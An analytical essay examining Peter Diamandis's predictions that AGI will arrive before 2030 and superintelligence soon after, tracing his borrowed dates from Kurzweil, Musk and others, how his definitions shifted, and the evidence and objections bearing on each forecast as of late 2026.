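# Peter Diamandis's Predictions of AGI Before 2030 and Digital Superintelligence

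## Who Diamandis is and what he means by AGI and superintelligence

Peter Diamandis is an American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for technical feats. Since 2023 he has told a large following of business owners and investors that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across intellectual tasks, will arrive before 2030. He predicts that digital superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, will follow soon after, and often adds that it will let people live far longer. He takes most of his dates from other people, chiefly the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and repeats them with approval.

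### From space prizes to abundance

Diamandis grew up on Long Island in a family of Greek immigrants and wanted to go to space. He earned a bachelor's degree in molecular genetics and a master's in aerospace engineering at MIT, then a medical degree at Harvard, but he does not work as a doctor, engineer or scientist. In the New Yorker profile *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, Tad Friend (2025) counted about two dozen businesses that Diamandis had founded, many of them related to space.

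Diamandis got the idea for the prizes from Charles Lindbergh's account of his flight to Paris. Lindbergh was competing for a $25,000 prize, and Diamandis was impressed that it had led aviators to spend a total of $400,000 trying to win it. In 1996 he announced a $10 million prize for commercial spaceflight, and eight years later a team backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it. The foundation later set prizes for carbon capture, deep-ocean exploration and children's literacy software. In his newsletter, *Metatrends*, Diamandis says it has launched more than $600 million in competitions, which he credits with more than $10 billion of research and development.

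In 2005 he read another book, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and decided that its subject mattered more than the space business. He and Kurzweil founded Singularity University in 2008. Friend likens it to a weeklong executive MBA in coming technologies, and lists Musk, Larry Page and Peter Thiel among its funders and supporters. So two of the men whose predicted dates for AI Diamandis now repeats were his partner and his backer long before most investors were asking about AGI. He calls Kurzweil his mentor and, on the jacket of Kurzweil's latest book, "the greatest oracle of our digital age".

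The idea Diamandis advocates in his own right is abundance. He traces it to a meeting with Kurzweil, where it struck him that the sun delivers an enormous amount of energy to the Earth in a form people cannot readily use. He concluded that energy is scarce only until someone builds the technology to capture it, and he came to think the same of almost everything else people lack. His 2012 book *Abundance*, written with Steven Kotler, sets out the case. In *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity*, Yusof (2026) summarises its argument that accelerating technology and the rise of individual innovators are the answer to the world's most pressing problems.

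Diamandis and Kotler have since returned to the thesis in *We Are as Gods*, which has an appendix of about a hundred charts on topics such as child mortality and literacy. They also concede that abundance has downsides, including obesity, depression and microplastics. In 2026, Diamandis discussed the book with the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating* and called technology the only force that turns scarcity into plenty. AI fits this thesis because expertise is also scarce, and machines might make it cheap. Diamandis told Yusof that he would never have imagined billions of people getting large language models (the systems behind chatbots) for free, and predicted that AI would solve "almost every problem we have".

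### The newsletter, the podcast and the summit

Diamandis reaches people mainly through three channels. One is the *Metatrends* newsletter, which he promises will show readers large trends at least ten years before everyone else. In his sales pitch, he describes its readers as the chief executives, founders and entrepreneurs of the world's most important companies.

His podcast, *Moonshots*, has the widest range of guests. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has appeared on it, and Diamandis has interviewed Musk twice, once for the podcast and once on stage at his own conference. The show also runs panel discussions of AI news with people such as Dave Blundin, Diamandis's partner in an AI venture fund. The podcast is free, and the notes to one 2025 episode include offers for listeners, including health tests from Fountain Life, a clinic company that Diamandis co-founded.

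The people who pay most are the members of Abundance360, which Diamandis started in 2013 after growing frustrated with Singularity University. The two were so similar that Singularity later bought Abundance360. Its main event is the Abundance Summit each March. In 2025, several hundred senior executives paid up to $50,000 each to spend four days at a resort in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. Joe Polish, a marketer who helped launch the programme, told Friend that the optimism reassures people, but that the events are driven by fear of missing out, including the fear of being left behind by AI. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon is good for that kind of business. That isn't evidence against the date, but it is a reason to establish exactly what he is predicting.

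A second reason is that, as Friend reports, Diamandis thinks the first step towards a desired future is to speak of it as if it were already here. He avoids the news and collects his evidence from conferences, scientific papers and start-ups' pitches to investors. He checks his colleagues' claims, but Friend calls him "a generous grader". Some of what sounds like forecasting in his talks is probably closer to exhortation, and his audience cannot easily tell the two apart.

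### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

None of the three main terms has an agreed test. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, partly because AI is now very good at some things and poor at others. A system could therefore meet one reasonable definition of AGI years before it meets another. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

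It happened again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) objected that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Even with a named test, people can disagree about the result, because the score can depend on the software set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the AI must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

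Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far above human level a machine must be. Fortune (2025) quotes two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", while Schmidt defines it as intelligence "beyond the sum of all humans". Schmidt's definition is much more demanding because it compares the machine with all humans combined, rather than with human performance in each field.

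The Singularity differs from AGI and superintelligence because it happens to people as well as to machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines it as the point when humans merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their brains, and become so intelligent that it is hard to imagine now. He borrowed the term from mathematics and physics as a metaphor, and does not think the rate of change will become infinite. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in about 2045.

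Diamandis once asked Kurzweil why the Singularity should take another sixteen years if AI reaches human level in 2029 and then improves exponentially. Kurzweil replied, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, that "our intelligence" will have become a thousand times greater by 2045, and that he does not picture AI as something separate from us. The 2029 date is therefore about what a machine can do by itself, while the 2045 date also depends on connecting machines to brains. Kurzweil expects that connection only in the 2030s, with the artificial part of the mind growing from then on. The jacket of his book also puts superintelligent AI in the 2030s, well before the Singularity.

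How much growth he has in mind is less clear. He spoke of a thousandfold increase on the podcast, but the book has minds expanding "many millions-fold" by 2045. The book also says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, it would double twelve times between 2029 and 2045, growing roughly 4,000-fold, which is more than enough for a thousandfold increase. A millionfold increase would take about twenty doublings, or nearly twenty-seven years, so reaching it by 2045 would also require better software or heavier spending.

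### How Diamandis's definition has moved

In 2022 Diamandis tied AGI to the Turing test, as Kurzweil does. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine converses with people by text and passes if they cannot tell it from a human being. Turing did not specify how to run the test, and the result can depend on the rules. A program that fools casual users for a few minutes might still fail under hours of determined questioning. Kurzweil has a bet about the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made much harder than those of other versions. Kurzweil believes that a machine that validly passes has mastered language and common sense as humans have.

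By December 2023, Diamandis had abandoned the Turing test, saying that AI had already passed it and that it was "no longer useful". By then he also treated AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as the same thing. There is some reason to equate them. Kurzweil argues that a machine able to pass a strict Turing test would be far better than the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this to pass, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine.

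But if AGI meant passing the Turing test, as it had for Diamandis in 2022, and AI had passed it by the end of 2023, then AGI was already here and he had nothing left to predict. He needed a higher bar to keep forecasting AGI, but he did not replace the Turing test with another test. He also now disagreed with Kurzweil, although their dates had not changed. Kurzweil's 2024 book still expects a valid pass by 2029, so both men could say "AGI by 2029" and mean different things.

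Diamandis's podcast did not make his meaning clearer. In *AGI Is Here You Just Don't Realize It Yet* (Diamandis, 2025), he hosted Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, who argued that AGI had in effect arrived. Gawdat cited, among other evidence, the scores of OpenAI's o3 model on an earlier ARC-AGI test, and he thought quibbling over definitions missed the point. The claim in the title is Gawdat's and should not be treated as Diamandis's own forecast, although Diamandis published it to his audience.

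In the 2026 conversation with Keating on Into the Impossible, he used the words in at least three ways. He spoke of "whatever the fuzzy definition of AGI is" when relaying the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that there was an even chance of reaching AGI without another breakthrough. He also used "AGI ASI" as a single term for a future system that would simulate billions of scenarios and pick the best outcome. And he described today's free chatbots as a "level of super intelligence", saying that they now score between the mid-130s and 140 on IQ tests. On the usual scale about one person in 260 scores above 140, so tens of millions of living people would outscore these chatbots. This use of the word therefore falls short of both Bostrom's definition and Schmidt's.

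Keating, who does not think AGI is here, was more exact about what would change his mind. He wants to see a model trained only on the physics available before about 1911 arrive at Einstein's account of gravity. Somebody could run this experiment, though the standard may seem strange or unfair because almost no human would meet it either.

By the end of November, Diamandis was again describing superintelligence as still in the future. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026) asks why humanity could not develop a superintelligence that is "godlike in its abilities" and also supports human flourishing. He borrows the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of a mother with her infant, which implies a gap far wider than ten or twenty points of IQ. In the same newsletter he hopes that people can guide themselves "through the Singularity" to a future of abundance, a looser use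 of the term than Kurzweil's. Diamandis expects some people to link their brains to AI, but he told Keating that others might instead have an assistant at their side, like Jarvis in the *Iron Man* films, and he told Friend he had qualms about sending Kurzweil's microscopic robots into the brain.

The choice of definition matters because Schmidt's forecasts suggest that AI may meet the different definitions years apart. In July 2025 he thought it reasonable to predict "AI savants in every field within five years", according to Fortune. A month earlier, while recording an episode of Moonshots (2025), he said that he saw digital superintelligence coming "within 10 years". If he is right on both counts, by 2030 every field could have an AI that far outdoes the best human specialist, while nothing yet matches all of humanity together. A prediction of "superintelligence by 2030" would then be right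 by Bostrom's definition, at least if a collection of specialists counts, but wrong by Schmidt's, possibly by five years. Musk also uses the higher standard. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years.

On *Moonshots*, Schmidt was asked when he saw "what you define as" digital superintelligence. His answer of ten years therefore depends on his own definition, and listeners can't check the prediction if someone repeats it without that definition.

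## The dates he published and how they stand

Diamandis has published at least a dozen dates for AGI or superintelligence since 2023. Almost all are other people's predictions, and he cites some of those people more than once, with different dates.

### Borrowed dates, 2023 to 2025

The closest he came to a forecast of his own was in *Unraveling the Future*, the hundredth episode of Singularity University's podcast. He evidently recorded it in spring 2023, because the host, Steven Parton, asks about the recent open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Diamandis gave Kurzweil's date as 2029 and Musk's as about 2025, and said that AGI would come somewhere in that period, which was "like tomorrow". When Parton asked about the dates, he replied "Yeah, I do", apparently meaning that he agreed with them, though the automatic transcript makes little sense at that point. Later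 he spoke of human-level intelligence "in 2029 or before". He more or less committed himself to a range, using the dates of two friends, Musk and Kurzweil, as its start and end.

In the same interview he said that the period anyone can predict is getting shorter. He cited Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who said he could see at most one or two years ahead. If Mostaque was right, Kurzweil's date, which was then six years away, did not deserve much confidence.

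In his newsletter that December, Diamandis repeated Kurzweil's 2029 date but gave Musk's forecast as "5 or 6 years", or late 2028 to late 2029. Musk's date had become three or four years later in well under a year. Musk may have had a more powerful system in mind the second time, but it is hard to tell because Diamandis was by then treating AGI and ASI as the same thing.

The Abundance Summit of March 2024 opened with the prediction that human-level AI would arrive before the decade ended. Diamandis also relayed a tweet in which Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. This is one of the more useful forecasts he has passed on because it dates each level separately. A month later, his newsletter gave a much wider range of estimates, from Musk's one to two years to Hinton's ten to twenty. Hinton's whole range falls after 2030,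 so readers could see that one of the most eminent people in the field disagreed with the date Diamandis favoured.

The next spring he was less balanced. Diamandis (2025), in *What you missed from the Abundance Summit*, listed ten predictions from the event, including Bitcoin at $1 million or more by 2030. The ninth, headed "AGI is Almost Here", came from Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. According to Diamandis, Kaplan expected AGI in two to three years, which means between March 2027 and March 2028. Diamandis quotes Kaplan on the chance of a good outcome (90% to 95%), but only paraphrases the date and does not explain what Kaplan meant by AGI. Kaplan did describe one recognisable threshold, when AI scientists are at least as good as people at AI research. With millions of them in each data centre, he said, "things are going to happen very quickly".

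Schmidt's forecast that summer was longer. The episode notes to Moonshots' *Ex-Google CEO* (2025) give 2035 as his date for superintelligence. According to the notes, he expected specialist "savants" within five years but put superintelligence well after them because he did not know whether they would ever unify into one system. On a panel in Saudi Arabia in November 2025 with Diamandis and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, he put the "San Francisco consensus" at three to four years and said he expected it to take longer, according to the notes on *Moonshots EP 206* (2025).

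### The 2026 statements

On 6 January 2026 Diamandis released an interview with Musk, recorded at Tesla's factory in Austin. Fortune reported that Musk said AGI would arrive that year and that by 2030 AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. Diamandis gave no date in his introduction, but he said it was "crystal clear" to him that "we are living through the singularity" (StationLM, *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy*, 2026). Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045.

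Three days later he asked his regular panel what AGI was and whether it had already arrived. His summary of the forecasts, in StationLM's *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), shows that he can be imprecise when he repeats other people's dates. He said that Musk expected AGI in 2026 and that Altman, Schmidt and others had told him nearly the same. He then said that Schmidt and Li, on stage with him, had thought it was five or six years away. Schmidt can't have held both views, and even the longer estimate is only about half the ten years Schmidt had given on the show in June.

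The panel did not settle the question. Alex Wissner-Gross argued that general intelligence had arrived long ago and that benchmarks were a better guide than arguments over the word. Salim Ismail thought AGI was a different kind of intelligence that complements human intelligence. Dave Blundin, who was working with AI agents seven or eight hours a day, thought people who debated the definition were missing out. Diamandis asked whether the term even mattered and called for better metrics.

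Kurzweil also came on *Moonshots* and disagreed with Musk. He told Diamandis that he stood by the 2029 date for AGI that he had predicted in 1999, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He expected 2026 to bring many things that would remind people of AGI, but said that "we really won't be convinced" until 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. His date therefore depends partly on when people will agree that AGI has arrived, which is a harder condition to meet than one company announcing it.

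Most of Diamandis's own dates are for when AI will solve particular fields. He and Wissner-Gross published a 92-page essay, *Solve Everything*, on 15 February, according to Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026). In the schedule given in Wissner-Gross's announcement, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, mathematics, code and physics are solved in 2026 and 2027; chemistry, materials science and biology between 2028 and 2031; and energy, climate, food and infrastructure by 2035. A field counts as solved when it reaches the top of the essay's six-stage scale, where its service is as boring and reliable as tap water.

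Diamandis was looser in his conversation with Keating on Into the Impossible, where he said that mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science would be solved, and that "within five years we are going to crush all these limitations". He added that this was partly a belief and could not be proved. Keating also asked him about Mostaque's forecast that in about 800 days humans would add negative economic value, meaning that a team would do better without them. Diamandis replied that he "would not disagree with that". Counting from 2026, the 800 days end in 2028 or early 2029. A machine that made people a hindrance in most work would be AGI by almost any definition, so this is probably as strong an endorsement of a date before 2030 as he has given.

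21st Century Tech's *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything* paraphrases an undated email in which he predicts that AGI will solve mathematics "within the next year". Taken literally, this goes further and puts AGI less than a year away. But the wording is the blogger's, and the post also calls companies such as OpenAI "AGIs", so it is weak evidence of what Diamandis meant.

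It is also unclear whether he has declared that AGI is already here. An interview he gave on Tom Bilyeu's show is titled "AGI Is Here — And Society Isn't Ready", but the title is weak evidence, since the similar title of his own 2025 episode reflected Gawdat's view. Summify's *AGI Is Here*, a machine-written summary of the interview, says he asserts that AGI has arrived but doesn't quote him saying so. It also says the interview mentioned Altman's belief that AGI is coming within a couple of years. TeamDay's *Diamandis* attributes to him, also without a quotation, the claim that the Singularity passed around 2020.

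In these statements, Diamandis never gives a single year for AGI as his own estimate. He gives a range built from two friends' dates, agrees with a third friend's date, and sets out a schedule for solving the sciences. He may have named a year elsewhere, since *Moonshots* alone had reached episode 241 by March 2026.

| Date | Channel | Claim | Whose forecast | What would count as success | Status in December 2026 |
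|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Singularity University podcast | AGI between about 2025 and 2029 | Musk and Kurzweil; Diamandis apparently agrees | AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence | Musk's date missed; Kurzweil's open |
| December 2023 | Newsletter | 2029; "5 or 6 years" | Kurzweil; Musk | For Kurzweil, a valid pass of a strict Turing test; for Musk, unclear | Open until the end of 2029 |
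| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | Human-level AI before the decade ends | Summit opening; matches Kurzweil's date | AI that matches people across intellectual tasks | Open |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI beyond any single human in 2025, beyond all combined by 2029 | Musk | AI that outdoes the best person at any task; then humanity as a whole | First date missed; second open |
| April 2024 | Newsletter | 1 to 2 years; 10 to 20 years | Musk; Hinton | AI at or above human level | Musk's window closed in April 2026 without agreement; Hinton's opens in 2034 |
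| March 2025 | Newsletter | AGI in 2 to 3 years | Kaplan | No stated test; AI as good as human AI researchers is a fair one | Window opens March 2027, closes March 2028 |
| July 2025 | *Moonshots* | Superintelligence within about 10 years | Schmidt | AI beyond the sum of all humans | Open until 2035 |
| November 2025 | Panel in Saudi Arabia | Superintelligence in 3 to 4 years | "San Francisco consensus"; Schmidt expects longer | As above | Open until late 2029 |
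| January 2026 | *Moonshots* | AGI in 2026; AI beyond all humans combined by 2030 | Musk | Human-level cognitive abilities; then as above | First date due this month, no agreement; second open |
| Early 2026 | *Moonshots* | AGI by 2029 | Kurzweil | General agreement that AGI is here | Open |
| February 2026 | *Solve Everything* | Maths, code and physics by 2027; chemistry and biology by 2031 | Diamandis and Wissner-Gross | Answers as reliable as tap water | Open |
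| 2026 | Keating's podcast | Maths and the sciences within 5 years | Diamandis and Wissner-Gross | Not stated | Open until 2031 |
| 2026 | Keating's podcast | Humans add negative economic value in about 800 days | Mostaque; Diamandis does not disagree | Teams do better without people | Open until 2028 or early 2029 |
| 2026 | Bilyeu's show | AGI is here | Credited to Diamandis, unconfirmed | Not stated | No agreement |

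### The dates that have fallen due

Musk's predictions for 2025 were wrong, as his own later forecast shows. In January 2026 he still placed AGI in the future, so it had not arrived in 2025, and neither had an AI smarter than any single human, since that is a higher bar.

Diamandis relayed another early date that failed. In the 2023 podcast, he said AI was already better than half of all programmers and would be better than all of them the next year. About a year after that deadline, in a clip he played to his January panel, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said Claude could write code about as well as many of the company's developers, which is remarkable but falls short of outperforming all programmers.

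Musk's forecast for 2026 has less than four weeks left, and some people would say it has already come true. In July Altman thought the singularity was already here, but an expert objected that a security breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face did not prove it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, believes society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). Huang and Brockman made their announcements in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

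*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) offers a way to check such claims against paid work. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise. The same table gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Huang and Brockman had in mind, so it fell short of a professional on roughly four projects in five. Fable 5.2 also fell short on most projects. Neither model matches humans across intellectual tasks, so on that definition Musk's 2026 date will almost certainly fail too.

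Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). After these results, the objection that models could not learn the rules of a new environment no longer held.

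Unreliability may partly explain why the same models still fail at most freelance jobs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the errors were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Small error rates matter in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a twenty-step project only about 54% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and that it never catches one. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough estimate.

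### The dates still open

Kaplan's window is the next to open, in March 2027. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen by about three percentage points a month since October 2025, and a crude extrapolation puts it at 90% around March 2028, when the window closes. The score has risen faster lately, which would bring the date forward, but the remaining projects may be the hardest, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely. Still, Kaplan's forecast now looks quite possible, though it seemed bold when Diamandis published it.

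Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI has held up best. Hassabis told Axios in May that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). So the date Diamandis has repeated most consistently is close to what the head of a leading laboratory expects. The prediction could still prove wrong, particularly if it requires everyone to be convinced that AGI has arrived.

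The superintelligence dates are harder to believe. In March 2024 Musk expected AI to surpass all humans combined by 2029. In January 2026 he said 2030, and in an interview with The Economist reported later that year he said about five years, or roughly 2031. Each time, the date was about five years away. No benchmark compares a machine with all of humanity, so even if Musk were right, people might not agree that he was. Schmidt's earlier milestone might be easier to recognise. In StationLM's *Eric Schmidt* (2026), an episode from March, he predicts recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, within two to three years. That could show by 2029 whether the faster forecasts are on course.

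The first of Diamandis's own deadlines is the end of 2027, for solving mathematics, code and physics. Mathematics has the best chance, since computers can check proofs and AI is already proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Physics is harder to promise by the same date, because a theory can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, and testing it requires building an experiment. Alongside the "Bright Path" to abundance by 2035, the essay describes two ways to fall short: a "Muddle Path", on which advertising and bureaucracy capture AI, and a "Dark Path", on which a safety incident freezes progress. If physics remains unsolved in 2028, Diamandis can therefore attribute the failure to institutions rather than to a mistake in his forecast.

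## His reasons for a date before 2030 and the objections to them

Diamandis gives four arguments for the 2029 date: Kurzweil's predictions have usually been right, experts have been moving towards his view, computing power keeps doubling, and the people who run AI companies expect AGI soon. Kurzweil's record matters most because the 2029 date is his prediction.

### Kurzweil's record

Diamandis wrote that 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", which he called "a stunning 86% accuracy rate". The engineer Dan Luu quotes the passage in *Futurist predictions* (2022) and traces how widely others have repeated the figure.

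In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) himself scored the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They are not all the predictions he had made since the 1990s, although Diamandis's wording suggests they are. He marked three as wrong and 17 as partially correct.

He graded his predictions generously. He said he had made them by decade, so he counted one as "essentially correct" if it seemed likely to come true within a year or two. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because he counted music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and added that chips with several cores would soon take the total past twelve.

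Even the number of predictions depends on how one divides the text. In an earlier review of the same book, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Readers objected that volunteers might not know which products already existed, or might read vague predictions less charitably than Kurzweil would. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and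 found 7% of the predictions accurate.

The allowance for lateness matters most for the AGI date. In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says that a pass in 2033 would lose him the bet but leave his vision "essentially correct". That is reasonable in an argument with Kapor, because Kurzweil thinks Kapor expects a pass to take centuries if it happens at all. But Diamandis uses Kurzweil's record to support a date before 2030, and a pass in 2033 would make him wrong.

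Kurzweil's record may still be more useful for AI than for other subjects. In 2020, one reader looking back at Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had predicted software much better.

Diamandis also dates Kurzweil's forecast too early. On *Moonshots* he told Kurzweil that Kurzweil had announced the 2029 date in 1989, according to the extract published by Lifeboat Foundation. But in *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Kurzweil expected computers to pass beyond reasonable dispute "sometime between 2020 and 2070", and added that his prediction might be no more accurate than Turing's. The publisher of Kurzweil's latest book traces the 2029 date to his books of 1999 and 2005. Kurzweil himself gives 1999, so he has held to the date for 27 years.

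### Whether experts are coming round

The second argument begins with Kurzweil's recollection that Stanford held a conference to discuss his 1999 prediction, and that a poll of several hundred AI experts put human-level AI about a hundred years away.

He probably means the symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised there on 1 April 2000. An attendee's report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), describes five hours of discussion before an overflow crowd of 700 to 800 people but doesn't mention a poll. Hofstadter said he had stacked the panel with people sympathetic to the idea of machine minds. In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, one of them, evidently the roboticist Hans Moravec, said the speakers had all been talking about thirty or forty years. That would have meant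 2030 to 2040, close to Kurzweil's date. If there was a poll, the hundred-year estimate must have come mainly from the audience, and a crowd that large probably wasn't all AI experts.

There is better evidence that Kurzweil was once in a small minority. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of those who answered a poll at a 2006 conference said computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. At most 18% expected it within fifty years. Many respondents were probably students, though, and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

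The rest of the story comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the expected date for AGI supposedly moved from 2042 in 2021 to 2030 in 2022. The 2042 date matches a question about "weakly general" AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that a single system must pass a set of tests, including solving the maths section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Passing these tests is far short of matching people across intellectual tasks.

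The 2030 figure probably comes from Metaculus's *As of July 1, 2022* (2020), a question about what date "top forecasters" would give on that day for the first AGI. The answer was June 2030. The 81 people who tried to predict that answer had a median guess of May 2035, so opinion had moved even faster than they expected. The figure probably refers to weak AGI too, since New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) reported that April that Metaculus's date for weak AGI was 2033, then added an update moving it to 2029.

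The shift was real, but it mainly concerned a modest milestone, and the forecasters were not necessarily AI experts, since anyone can take part in Metaculus. The dates have also moved later. The Decoder reported January 2026 for weak AGI, but by October 2025 the estimate on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. One of the "key factors" that users had voted for on that page was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

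Other panels give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They answered in April and May, before the autumn's new models. This milestone is also broader than most definitions of AGI, because falling short in a single occupation would delay it. Someone could therefore accept both 2029 for AGI and 2047 for the panel's milestone. Those dates are harder to reconcile with Diamandis's view that superintelligence will follow soon after AGI, since a superintelligence should beat good professionals at all desk work.

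Some people who expect a later date have not underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate.

### What repeated doubling gives

Diamandis's third argument is that repeated doubling quickly produces very large increases. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. How soon that happens depends on how long each doubling takes. Musk has said that the computing power available for AI grows tenfold every six months, which means it doubles about every 1.8 months.

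| Rate of growth | Time to a millionfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every six months (Musk) | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| One doubling a year | 20 years | 30 years |
| One doubling every 16 months (Kurzweil, computing per dollar) | about 27 years | 40 years |

The billionfold gain from today's level would come in 2031 at Musk's rate but in 2056 at one doubling a year. The argument therefore supports an early date only if growth continues at close to Musk's rate, which it can't do for long. With the same chips, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts would need 100 terawatts after a millionfold expansion, about five times the power the world now uses for all purposes. Chips a hundred times more efficient would reduce this to one terawatt, which is the output of about a thousand large nuclear reactors, and these would all have to be built within three years.

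Kurzweil's case for continued growth is more careful than Musk's figure. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. But he argues that when one slows, people work harder on its replacement, as they did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Engineers also use each generation of computers to design the next. By his count, computing per dollar had kept growing this way for 110 years by 2010, through two world wars and the Depression.

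Luu objects that Kurzweil extrapolates from the shape of the curve and ignores the technology behind it. In the early 2000s, when Kurzweil was predicting ever faster growth, semiconductor engineers already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Even undergraduate courses covered the problem. A replacement for shrinking transistors may well turn up, but no one can predict when from the old curve.

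More computing power also doesn't automatically produce more intelligence, because developers have to turn a machine's calculations into ability through training. Kaplan, whose AGI date Diamandis relays, measured part of this relationship with colleagues in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as the twentieth root of the computation used to train it. The twentieth root of a million is about two, so a millionfold increase in computation would only halve the error.

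Halving a model's error could still greatly increase what it can do. Better algorithms also help, and this year's benchmark scores rose far faster than compute alone would have led anyone to expect. There is no fixed rate for converting compute into intelligence, so a billionfold gain in compute does not mean a mind a billion times more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* raises a similar doubt about Kurzweil's 2045 date, which he sets at the point when new hardware will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. It isn't clear why the great disruption would require that much power, or why the events he predicts for the early 2030s wouldn't cause it first.

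Diamandis compares the gap between people and a future AI to the gap between a hamster and a human. A hamster has about 90 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, a ratio of a little under a thousand, or roughly ten doublings. A millionfold gap would be about the square of that ratio, and a billionfold gap about its cube. The comparison makes a large difference in ability easy to picture, but neuron counts are a poor measure of ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The arrangement of neurons evidently matters a great deal, and how developers use their chips probably does too.

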